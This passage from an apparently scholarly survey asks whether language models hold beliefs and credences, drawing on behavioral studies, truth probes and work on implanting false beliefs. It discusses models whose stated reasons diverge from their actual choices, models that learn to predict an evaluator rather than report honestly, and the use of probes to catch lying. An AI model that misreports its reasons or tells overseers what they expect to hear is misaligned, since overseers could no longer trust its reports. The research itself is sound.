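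The fitted thresholds help distinguish these possibilities from having no credence. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the study, had thresholds close to those in the prompts. The thresholds for Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off and depended on how the prompt described the choice. Models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms, but their choices varied systematically with z under each description. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even weaker models can have degrees of belief, though they may not hold them as probabilities and then apply the stated rule.

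This is the kind of tie that worried Lewis. The difference could come from the model's desires, if it is risk-averse, or be an error, if it misreads the odds. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether the behavior is rational, but the credence is the same under either explanation. Some of the bets against stated probabilities that Pal and colleagues observed may have a similar explanation, though the models they tested had little chance to reason first, whereas Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before every answer.

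### Different reasoning, different credence

A model that reasons before answering may reason differently each time. Smolin and Wilder tested how much this matters with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each domain, they had each model write five separate discussions of how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They then continued each discussion five times with a request for a probability, which gave 750 probabilities per model and domain.

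About half of the variation within a case came from differences between discussions. If one discussion of a Werewolf player leads to answers around 0.3 and another to answers around 0.6, an average of 0.45 would describe neither discussion well.

In a second experiment, they produced 20 discussions of each case and gave all 16 prompts after each one. Answers that followed one discussion predicted answers that followed another fairly well, so instances of a model tend to share beliefs. But predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same discussion. Researchers can use this comparison to test whether to attribute a belief to the weights or to a single instance. If evidence from other chats predicts a chat as well as evidence from the chat itself, they can attribute the belief to the weights without making predictions less accurate, but if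 it predicts less well, the instance has beliefs of its own.

### Whether successful prediction shows belief

A spreadsheet that calculated a patient's risk of kidney disease and compared it with the threshold in the prompt would pass Smolin and Wilder's test perfectly. An interpretationist could accept that the spreadsheet has a very thin sort of belief, or could object that it does nothing else with the number. Someone who believes a patient is probably ill would also ask about symptoms and be surprised by a healthy test result. The 16 prompts do not test for any of this. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

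It is also unclear when the model acquired the credence. Every prompt asked for reasoning first, so a model may have worked out its view of the patient anew each of the 16 times. That would show a stable disposition to form a certain belief when given certain evidence, which, as Audi argued, is different from already having the belief.

The bridge record raises a further difficulty, because a prompt that asks when a bridge opened contains no evidence about the answer, and the model has to rely on what it learned in training. In Smolin and Wilder's cases, the prompt contained most of the relevant evidence. A model could be very consistent in judging a patient from a profile and still be inconsistent about facts it has half learned. A researcher could test this with the same method, by giving a model 16 prompts about the opening date of each of 500 bridges and checking whether one credence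 per bridge predicts the answers.

### Whether measured confidence tracks real credence

Keeling and Street distinguish two meanings of "credence". The behaviorist meaning, common in economics, treats an agent's credences as just the numbers that best fit its choices. The mentalist meaning treats them as real states that help cause those choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who measure a model's confidence usually intend the mentalist meaning, because they hope to learn how the model works and whether it reports its own state honestly.

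Their case against reading credences from token probabilities shows how hard the measurement is. Suppose that a model, asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.12, and irrelevant tokens the remaining 0.08. Three rules for finding its credence give three results:

| Rule | Credence |
|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 |
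| Add words that mean the same as "Yes" | 0.60 |
| Divide that sum by the total for all yes and no words | 0.75 |

The simplest rule, which treats the probability of a single word such as "Yes" as the model's credence, arbitrarily favors that word over its synonyms. Adding the synonyms' probabilities still leaves some probability on irrelevant tokens, so the credences for yes and no add up to less than 1. Dividing by the total for yes and no solves that problem but ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of saying "Probably" with the degree of confidence that the word conveys. Rewording the question would also change all the numbers.

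Keeling and Street object to stated confidence because it comes from a random draw, so whether a model reports its credence correctly depends partly on luck. Counting answers over many runs reduces the role of luck, but the counts also depend on temperature and other sampling settings. For example, top-p, a common setting, discards the least likely tokens before the draw, and a strict value can make almost any model look certain. They suggest that a temperature of 1 with nothing discarded would avoid these distortions. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the frequencies should match the model's credences.

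Smolin and Wilder's results address part of this. Although a single report is a random draw, for the best models it is usually close enough to z to predict most of what the other answers predict. The method also doesn't depend on any single wording, because it uses what 16 prompts have in common.

Smolin and Wilder's work does not meet the demand for a mechanism, because they inferred z from outputs, and a number that predicts outputs well need not correspond to any state that produces them. Their work supports attributing credences in the behaviorist sense, which is all an interpretationist needs. Researchers would have to look inside the model to establish credences in the mentalist sense.

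### Goldstein's argument that next-word predictors must be incoherent

Goldstein argues that no amount of training will make a language model fully coherent, because choosing the most likely next word is a different kind of task from choosing the best action.

In his central example, A and B are events that can't both happen. The model's token probabilities are divided between three views of how likely they are:

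| View | Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent, since the last column is the sum of the two before it. Suppose someone asks about A, B, and "A or B" in separate chats, and the model always gives its most probable answer. It answers 30% for A and 40% for B, following view 1. For "A or B", views 2 and 3 both give 30%, and together they are more probable than view 1, so the model answers 30%, which is lower than its answer for B alone.

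This would cost the model money. It would pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A happens and $40 for a similar ticket on B, and it would sell a ticket on "A or B" for $30, leaving it down $40. If A or B happens, it wins $100 on one ticket and owes $100 on the one it sold. If neither happens, no ticket pays, so it loses $40 either way.

A person with the same uncertainty would average the three views, giving 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which add up. The model goes wrong because it picks a winner for each question separately, as majority voting does with the bridge record. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* similarly hypothesizes that language models pick up contradictions by combining the views of many authors. Its experiments supported this, and the models became more consistent after training on text in which they had drawn out the consequences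 of their own claims.

Goldstein extends the argument to choices. A model could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would then pay a small fee for each swap until it was back where it started. He grants that people have incoherent preferences too, and that a system can have beliefs even if it makes random errors or has a few specific biases, as long as it mostly pursues its goals. But he thinks language models don't fit this description, because their token probabilities explain everything they do better than any beliefs and desires could.

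The newer results count against that last step. A credence, a threshold and some noise predict the best models' answers well, and Goldstein says this sort of pattern would be enough for belief. The token probabilities don't offer a rival explanation in practice, because someone has to run the model on a new prompt to find them, while an observer who has inferred z can predict the answer beforehand. Similarly, a full description of Karl's neurons would not show that he has no beliefs.

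Goldstein also objects that token probabilities produce an output without any role for desire. But when Smolin and Wilder changed the stated severity of an error, the best models changed their decisions roughly as an agent weighing probability against severity would. Their behavior therefore depends on both, whatever happens inside them.

Goldstein's case is stronger on coherence itself. All 16 of Smolin and Wilder's prompts concern a single event, so Smolin and Wilder never compare a model's probabilities for A, B, and "A or B". A model could pass their test and still accept the three losing tickets. Filbry and colleagues did compare related events. They found frequent incoherence across separate chats, but much less within one chat for two of their models. Goldstein's account predicts this improvement, because once a chat contains the model's earlier answers of 30% and 40%, only one coherent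 answer is left. He suggests that the agent, if there is one, may belong to a single conversation rather than to the model.

The claim that incoherence is unavoidable depends on two assumptions. The first is that token probabilities respect logical relations between claims, so that the weight on "A or B is 70% likely" matches the weight on the view that implies it. The second is that the probabilities stay spread over several answers when the question is about chances. A model that reasons first can undermine the second assumption by listing the three views, calculating 21% and then giving that number with near certainty. Goldstein replies that training on varied text rewards spread-out predictions. That is true of the first stage of training, but later stages often reward correct answers, which can favor a single well-calculated number. Even so, answers in Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment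 still varied after the model had finished reasoning. Incoherence across separate chats is therefore common, but Goldstein has not shown that it must be widespread enough to rule out belief.

### In-between believing

Interpretationists look for the best overall theory of a system, so they have a reason, which dispositionalists lack, to prefer an account on which the model really believes one thing. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) describes people who have only some of the dispositions typical of a belief. He argues that once we know which ones they have, there may be nothing more to find out about whether they hold the belief.

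Ellen studied Spanish for four years and agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. When she speaks, however, she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine if the anarchist is a man. Whether to say that she believes the rule depends on the purpose. If we want to know which side she would take in a debate, we can say that she does, but if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes when speaking Spanish, we should say that she doesn't.

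In an example from Schwitzgebel, Geraldine's son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to friends and defends him to her husband, but she is afraid when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit it to her therapist. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is at work and not thinking about her son. He answers that she is between believing and not believing that her son smokes, and that once someone has described all her dispositions, "there are no further facts to report."

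Schwitzgebel excuses some departures from the profile, which then don't count against a belief. Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, but he might keep quiet about it because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. Excused departures are usually confined to particular circumstances, and Joe would act like a believer again if the bomb were gone. Schwitzgebel offers no rule for deciding which departures to excuse and thinks none is likely to be found.

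The same approach works for models. A refusal that follows from a developer's rule is excused, and so is a false line in a play. The denial under prompt 3 in the bridge record has no excuse, because the researcher has ruled out role-play, deference and lying. On Schwitzgebel's account, the model is therefore between believing and not believing that the bridge opened before 1900. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* recommends describing the dispositions in more detail in such cases, rather than simply attributing or denying the belief. For the bridge, that means saying which prompts produce which answer.

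A person or a language model can partly match a belief by showing it in response to some prompts but not others. Schwitzgebel can recognize the surnames of many college acquaintances but can't always recall them unprompted. Language models have shown a similar pattern, called the reversal curse. Goldstein describes a model that had learned the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" but couldn't say who the first woman in space was. The problem was much less common in GPT-4 than in GPT-3. "It believes that Tereshkova was first" would describe such a model well for someone asking it about Tereshkova, but poorly for someone asking it about space travel.

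### Credences that shift with context

Schwitzgebel rejects describing Geraldine as having a credence of about 0.6 that her son smokes, because she isn't mildly confident that he does. In some situations she is quite sure that he smokes, and in others she is quite sure that he doesn't.

In *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, Rowbottom (2007) replies that credences can cover such cases if they can change with context. A person's credence in a claim depends on their background information, so it could be 0 with one set of information and 1 with another. It might also change with mood, although that would be irrational. Rowbottom suggests that in-between believing may simply be having a credence that is highly sensitive to context. Rowbottom's later paper *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* applies this idea to people who act against what they sincerely say, such as someone who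 says that death isn't bad but trembles when it seems near.

Rowbottom also gives an example in which there does seem to be a further fact. A man skates warily on thin ice, shudders and imagines disaster, but he doesn't warn anyone or object when other people say that the ice is safe. He matches only part of the profile, yet he may be a nasty prankster who is certain that the ice is thin and hopes to see someone fall through. Rowbottom accepts that Schwitzgebel's excuses can deal with this case, because a wish to deceive excuses the silence. But an observer must work out what the prankster wants before applying that excuse. Dispositionalists who want to distinguish a deceptive model from an in-between one will therefore need some of the interpretationist's method.

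Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment suggests a way to choose between the two accounts. Rowbottom's description is better if all of a model's answers within one context fit a single credence and only that credence differs between contexts. If the answers within one context don't fit any single credence, a credence that shifts between contexts can't explain them, and the model is in between believing and not believing, in Schwitzgebel's sense. The results for Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 partly support Rowbottom's description, because answers that followed the same discussion generally predicted each other better than answers that followed different discussions.

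Rowbottom's account is less useful for the bridge record, because none of prompts 1 to 3 contains evidence about the bridge and the researcher knows of no feature that separates prompt 3 from the other two. Saying that the model's credence that the bridge opened before 1900 is high under prompts 1 and 2 and low under prompt 3 would only restate the record. Separate credences would start to explain the answers if, for instance, the model turned out to give late dates whenever a prompt mentioned engineering.

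The question about Geraldine at work also arises for a model that nobody is using. The model then has no context, and so no context-dependent credence. Rowbottom could say only what the weights would lead it to believe in different chats, which is close to Schwitzgebel's description of its dispositions.

### Stated reasons and actual choices

A model's stated reason for a choice may not match the way it chooses. Freedman and Toni (2026) measured this mismatch in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. The title draws on Schwitzgebel's more recent view that belief depends on behavior and conscious experience rather than on a system's deep architecture.

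Freedman and Toni gave models pairs of options with four features, each rated low, medium or high. Neither option was better on every feature. For example, one drug might be more effective but less safe than another, and the model had to choose the one that would do more for patients over five years. Similar problems compared public policies or software. The researchers tested two versions each of GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, one with little or no reasoning and one that reasoned before answering. In every problem, the model chose an option and named the feature that mattered most.

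For each model and subject, they fitted an equation to 4,800 answers on 400 problems:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄.

Each d is the difference between A and B on one feature, from −2 to 2, and each β is the weight the model seems to give that feature. Suppose the weight is 1.0 for effectiveness and 0.8 for safety. If A is one level better on effectiveness and B is two levels better on safety, effectiveness adds 1.0 in favor of A and safety adds 1.6 in favor of B. If the other features are equal and β₀ is zero, the equation predicts B, mainly because of safety.

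On 100 new problems, the equation predicted the models' choices 80.4% of the time. The feature a model named matched the equation's main reason only 61.0% of the time. At most three of the four listed features can favor the chosen option, so this match is less impressive than it sounds. Having the models reason first raised the match in every subject for three of the four models but lowered it for Ministral, whose reasoning version was a separately trained model.

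In some of the mismatches, two features mattered almost equally. The stated feature differed from the calculated one 42% of the time when the gap between the two largest contributions was in the smallest quarter, and 11% of the time when it was in the largest quarter. The models also weren't naming features at random. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, models named packaging as the main reason in only about 0.3% of cases.

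Freedman and Toni took 314 problems where the two reasons differed and removed each feature in turn to find out which reason was the real one. Removing the feature the equation had picked changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the feature the model had named changed it 36.0% of the time. Some of these changes must have been chance, because two answers to versions of the same problem agreed only about 73% of the time to begin with. But chance would affect both figures, so it doesn't explain the gap.

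Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have "superficial belief" only in a weak sense, confined to decisions of this kind. Even then, "belief" may not be the right word. A weight on safety could reflect a belief that safety does more for patients, or a stronger desire for safety. We can't tell which from the choices alone, so an interpretationist would want to see whether the weights changed when the model learned something new about what helps patients.

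The study also gives a reason to be cautious about trusting a model's account of itself. Smolin and Wilder report that capable models' stated probabilities predict their decisions well, but Freedman and Toni's models were less reliable about why they had chosen an option. The two studies used mostly different models, so differences in capability may partly explain the contrast. Still, if a model says it chose a drug for its effectiveness, but its choices change mainly with safety, the choices are better evidence of its priorities.

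## Using the model's internal states to settle the question

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's hidden credence from its outputs, so the model may have no internal state that corresponds to it. With an open model, researchers can look for such a state in the activations. If a state marks "the bridge opened before 1900" as true even while the model denies it, that might show which of its two answers the model believes. A state like this might also show what a model believes when it doesn't answer.

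### How a truth probe works

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare using a truth probe to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim they are thinking about. The probe receives only the model's activations and never the statement itself. To build one, a researcher has to:

1. Collect statements whose truth is settled, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and label each one true or false.
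2. Give each statement to the model and save the activations at one layer (one stage of the network's computation). Most researchers save them at the last token, the only position that has received information from the whole statement.
3. Fit a classifier that separates the activations of true statements from those of false ones.
4. Test it on statements about subjects that were not in the training data.

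Suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers instead of thousands, and averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The difference, (2, −1), is the direction from false to true. To score a new statement, the researcher multiplies its two activations by 2 and −1 and adds the results. The point midway between the averages, (2, 1.5), scores 2.5. This is the threshold, and any statement that scores above it is classified as true. A statement with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, which is 1.5 above the threshold.

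That margin can't be read directly as a degree of belief, because its size depends on the scale of the probe's direction. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−m)), turns a margin m of 1.5 into 0.82. A probe with the direction (4, −2) would classify every statement the same way but double the margin to 3, which the formula turns into 0.95. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds that a score of 0.5 might mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't separate the statements.

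Probes can still be good at sorting true statements from false ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Bürger and colleagues that used activations from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B and was 94% accurate on a test set of clear truths and lies. But that accuracy is measured against the facts, and a probe's outputs could match the facts without reflecting the model's beliefs.

### Four conditions on a belief-like representation

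Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet before anyone treats it as a belief:

| Condition | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | Read the probe on settled facts, such as the locations of large cities |
| Coherence | The readings roughly obey logic and survive rewording | Compare "the cup is to the right of the dog" with "the dog is to the left of the cup", and each with its negation |
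| Uniformity | One method of reading works for every subject | Train the probe on cities and test it on plants |
| Use | The model draws on the state to decide what to output | Alter the state and see whether the output changes to match |

Accuracy is a condition because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. Davidson similarly assumes, when interpreting a stranger, that most of the stranger's beliefs about obvious things are true. The condition applies only to settled questions, so a researcher can't use it to check a probe on whether humans have free will, although a probe would often be most useful for contested claims like this.

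Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model would still have beliefs in some sense if it represented truth differently for each subject. But nobody could read its belief about a new subject without first finding where it represents truth for that subject.

To illustrate use, they imagine a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. A researcher shifts its activations towards representing "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. Real cases are harder because nobody fully knows how a model turns beliefs into text. A model whose goal is to inform and one whose goal is to deceive would both benefit from true beliefs, but would use them differently.

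All four conditions come in degrees, and none is enough alone. In any set of statements about settled facts, the true ones are also those that scientists accept, that most Westerners believe, and that are easy to verify online. A probe that detected one of these other properties instead of truth would still score well for accuracy. It could also score well for coherence, since what most Westerners believe is fairly consistent.

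### Why the early probes failed

Herrmann and Levinstein arrived at these conditions after testing two of the first truth probes. Azaria and Mitchell had trained one of them on about 6,000 labelled statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. It worked well on a subject left out of its training, which looked like evidence of uniformity. But the training statements did not include negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for the model LLaMA 30B and added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, where guessing gives about 50%. Accuracy did not recover when they trained the probe on some other negated sentences. The probe had apparently learned something that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences.

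The second probe, by Burns and colleagues, needed no labels. It looked for a pattern in pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe gives the two sentences the numbers a and b, its penalty for the pair is

(1 − a − b)² + min(a, b)².

The first term is zero when the numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann report that in their tests on LLaMA 30B, the simplest version of this probe had average penalties of only 0.002 to 0.004 but was just 53 to 56% accurate. The probe had found a property other than truth that reverses between a sentence and its negation.

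The formula also shows why this probe's outputs are not credences. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 get a penalty of 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 get a penalty of only 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards extreme numbers even if the model is unsure.

### What later probes found

Bürger and colleagues offered a possible explanation for the trouble with negation. According to Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), the explanation is that models have a general truth direction and a second one that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Suppose true statements score +1 and false ones −1 on the general direction. On the second direction, affirmative statements get the same scores and negated ones get the opposite scores. Training a probe only on affirmative statements doesn't separate the two directions, so the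 probe may add them. True and false affirmatives then score +2 and −2, but every negated statement scores 0. If the probe gives the second direction more weight than the first, it classifies negated statements backwards, which would explain accuracy below 50%.

Researchers have also made progress in testing whether models use their internal representations of truth. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether a statement was true and found that altering the activations along a truth direction could change the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the evidence for such use unclear.

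Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) give the most direct assessment in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, which tests models against all four conditions. They found strong accuracy in large models, but coherence was only moderate. Pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed what the models did, and training probes on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads, the small components that move information from one token to another.

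The general claim that probes cannot find anything like truth is therefore out of date. But when a model's answers conflict, coherence is the most important condition. If a probe sometimes gives conflicting readings for a claim and its rewording, a single reading is a poor way to decide between the model's yes and no answers.

### Separating "neither" from true and false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad identify three mistaken assumptions behind most truth probes. One is that every statement is either true or false to the model, so a probe with only two labels has to classify even statements about things the model has never encountered. Another is that the labels people give to statements match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has learned nothing about Bissau has no basis for representing it as false. The third is that the model's internal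 state at the last token contains all the information the probe needs.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built their own probe with three labels: true, false and neither. For statements that are neither, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They collected roughly 22,700 statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, of which about 6,250 concerned invented things. They applied the probe to every token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false until "Latvia", so in training they first found the tokens with the strongest signal and kept only those from the part that completes the claim. They then trained one classifier for each label and combined the three classifiers' outputs into probabilities.

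A study of 16 open models found that they do not represent truth and falsehood simply as opposite ends of one line, and that they have a separate internal signal for "neither". Common probes did not find a truth direction that carried over reliably to new data, and they sometimes did worse than just asking the model.

The probe can also give a set of labels instead of one. Conformal prediction makes the set large enough to contain the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This could help with prompt 4 in the bridge record, where the model gave no answer. If the set for "the bridge opened before 1900" contains only "true", the model may have had an answer and withheld it. If the set contains only "neither", the model probably has no information about the bridge. A set with both "true" and "false" suggests uncertainty.

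The 90% guarantee applies to the label people gave the statement, so it is subject to the mismatch Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn about. All the examples of "neither" are also about invented things, so the probe may be detecting unfamiliar names rather than missing beliefs.

### How far the verdicts move

A belief should not vanish because of an irrelevant change. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests this with P-StaT, a method that changes what counts as true and then checks whether true statements keep their status. This differs from the graded stability measure, which tests whether a belief survives when other claims are assumed to be true.

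They used 16 open models and the three-label method of training, and made the same change in two ways. In the first, they retrained the probe with statements about invented things labelled as true. In the second, they left the probe out, placed 100 such statements in the prompt, and asked the model whether a real fact was true, false or neither. They then repeated both with statements from well-known fiction, such as that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. The table gives the share of true statements that counted as true before the change but not after it:

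| Subject | Probe, invented | Probe, fictional | Answers, invented | Answers, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Words | 32.7% | 4.1% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

Invented material did more damage than fiction in every row of the table. Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity matters, because models represent well-known fiction as distinct from fact but represent invented statements as close to real ones.

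The shares for answers understate the change, because a model can't drop a belief it didn't express. Before any change, the models called only 61% of the true city statements true, and they dropped 59% of those when the prompt contained invented cities. The same calculation gives losses of 66% for medicines and 53% for words. For the probes, the losses are 2% for cities, 6% for medicines and 47% for words.

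Retraining a probe changes the probe but not the model's activations, so the 2.1% measures how easily new labels move the boundary between true and not true. Even labelling random numbers as true changed the probe's classification of 1.8% of the city statements. Adding 100 sentences to a prompt, by contrast, changes what the model computes. These results therefore don't show that the model's beliefs about cities are steady and only its answers are shaky. To compare beliefs and answers fairly, a researcher could keep the original probe and apply it after the model has processed the 100 sentences. If the probe still classified the real cities correctly while the answers changed, the belief would look steadier than the answers.

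The starting figures are more informative. The probes classified 94% of the true city statements as true, while the models called 61% of them true when asked. Some of the gap may come from requiring the models to answer with a single letter, and a probe biased towards "true" would score well on a list of only true statements. Still, the gap suggests that small open models often contain information about a fact that their answers do not express.

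### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Researchers rarely know what a model believes before they test a probe, but they can get around this by giving the model a belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible reports of events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were plainly false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

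Researchers compared three methods of implanting a claim in a model: stating it persuasively in the model's instructions, editing the weights directly, and training the model further on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the claim for granted. They then tested how deeply the model believed the claim in three ways. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven. It should keep the belief when someone tells it that its training included something false and asks what it really believes. Its activations for the claim should also resemble those for ordinary truths.

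Editing the weights mostly failed to implant the claims. Models trained on documents used the implanted claims in new tasks and defended them through four rounds of argument with another model, except for some of the most obviously false ones. In a different model, Qwen3 32B, extra reasoning made almost no difference, even when it was told to look for contradictions. Claims stated in the instructions also affected new tasks, but models often abandoned them when challenged.

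Truth probes did not detect that last difference. Slocum and colleagues counted an implant as successful if the probe classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. Both instructions and documents usually met this standard, except for the most obviously false claims. A researcher who relied on the probe would therefore attribute much the same belief to a model that will defend a claim and to one that will drop it when first challenged. The probe may still be right, since an instruction can temporarily change what a model believes, but it doesn't show how long the belief will last.

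A stricter probe did find a difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they had not implanted for comparison. They trained probes on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. The probes identified most of the false implants but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

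Slocum and colleagues are cautious about concluding that the model secretly knew the other implants were false. One of these probes responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. The probe could have been responding to this trace of how the model learned the claim.

The trained model used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The standard probe also did not reliably classify such obviously false claims as true. In this case, it is hard to tell from the activations which behavior reveals the belief.

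### Whether internal evidence can stand alone

Mendozza and Søgaard locate beliefs in the model's internal states. They argue that their results support attributing attitudes such as belief to language models on some standard accounts, including minimal functionalism, a modest version of the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays. Herrmann and Levinstein had given a practical reason to start with internal states. Researchers have perfect access to a model's activations, whereas the model can act only through text, makes no long-term plans, and has no obvious reason to care about winning a bet.

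Friedman and Duede reply that probes cannot rule out rival explanations. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of the trial without believing it. Acceptance guides behavior, applies across many subjects and has to be fairly consistent, so an accepted claim could meet much the same conditions as a believed one. But acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief should vary only with the evidence. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the stakes, keep the evidence the same, and see whether the model's behavior changes.

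They also borrow an argument from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues. Some electric fish adjust their signals when another fish's signal interferes. Scientists studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They did not learn that prey produce narrower signals until they watched fish hunt. When they applied those narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism. Similarly, someone who reads a model's activations only on bare sentences about cities might miss the states that matter when the model is performing a task.

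The argument from limited behavior has weakened somewhat since 2024. Friedman and Duede point out that models now search the web, send emails and run code, and these actions are all evidence of what the models believe. Smolin and Wilder showed that answers to 16 prompts can be enough to estimate a capable model's credence about a case.

But Friedman and Duede's objection counts only against using probes alone. A researcher can read a probe while changing the stakes. If the model's answer changes to "the bridge is safe" when a deadline approaches, and the probe still classifies that sentence as false, acceptance is a better explanation than belief. Behavior alone would have shown only that the answer changed. The use condition already requires some behavioral evidence, because nobody can tell whether a model uses a state without observing its behavior when the state changes. Friedman and Duede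 say that internal methods may produce important results, but not most of the explanation.

### Why training for honest reports may not work

Probes would matter less if developers could train a model to report its beliefs honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that one broad kind of training cannot guarantee this.

In the paper's example, a model learns to say whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. The model could learn to report whether it thinks the code is correct, or it could learn to predict what the engineer will say. Because every mark during training is right, both policies earn full marks. They can give different answers later, when the model sees code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. A model that has learned to predict the engineer's answer will call this code correct even if it believes otherwise.

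The theorem says that training may produce the second kind of model, under these assumptions:

- The feedback depends only on the model's behavior and on things the developers can observe.
- The training method has no preference among models that perform perfectly in training.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations.
- The model and its developers divide up the world in the same way, so that every question refers to something in the model's own picture of it.
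- The model is right about what it directly observes, and an honest answer is the one it considers most probable.

If the evaluator does make mistakes in training and the model can learn their pattern, then under some further technical assumptions, every model that performs optimally in all situations will predict the evaluator instead of answering honestly.

The main theorem shows only that training of this kind may produce a dishonest model, so it could still produce an honest one. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that favor honest models over equally successful dishonest ones. The paper suggests using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to provide some of the feedback. The theorem wouldn't apply to that training, but the training would need a probe that already identifies beliefs correctly. Training a model to satisfy the probe could also change the model's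 activations until the probe no longer works.

A similar ambiguity arises for a probe trained on human labels, although the theorem is not about probes. The probe might learn to detect what the model takes to be true or what the labeller would call true. The two differ only on claims that the labeller gets wrong, which are the claims for which a probe would be most useful.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

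Suppose a researcher has a probe that does reasonably well on all four conditions. The researcher copies the first three chats in the bridge record and adds the sentence "The bridge opened before 1900" to each copy. The probe classifies the sentence as true in all three, even though the model answered no to prompt 3.

How much weight to give the probe depends on how often the probe and the model's answers are wrong. Suppose, generously, that the probe matches the model's belief 94% of the time, that the model's plain answers match it 98% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Only the probe will be wrong in 5.9% of cases (0.06 × 0.98), and only the answer in 1.9% (0.94 × 0.02), so the probe will be wrong in about three quarters of the disagreements. But if the model is under pressure to mislead, and its answers match its beliefs only 80% of the time, the answer will be wrong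 in about 80% of the disagreements. A probe can therefore be very useful for catching lies even if it is nearly useless for correcting honest answers.

Further tests can help the researcher choose between at least five verdicts:

| Verdict on prompt 3 | What further tests should show |
|---|---|
| The probe is wrong | Its readings change when the sentence is reworded, or it also classifies the negation as true |
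| The model believes the bridge is old and is misreporting this | It says yes once the motive for saying no is gone |
| It has the information but not the belief | Altering the internal state changes none of its answers |
| It accepts the "no" for the task at hand | The answer varies with the stakes or the purpose of the task, while the evidence stays the same |
| It is in between believing and not believing | Altering the state changes its answers to some prompts but not to others, and no motive explains the difference |

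The researcher had already found no sign of lying, role-play or deference in the bridge record, so the second verdict is unlikely. The first is the easiest to check. If the probe passes, the researcher can weaken the internal state and ask all three questions again. If the answers to prompts 1 and 2 change to no, the state influences those answers. But prompt 3 produced a no even while the state was present, so just saying that the model believes the bridge is old would leave out an important part of its behavior. The same pattern could arise if a model had separate mechanisms for knowing a fact and for confirming it when asked.

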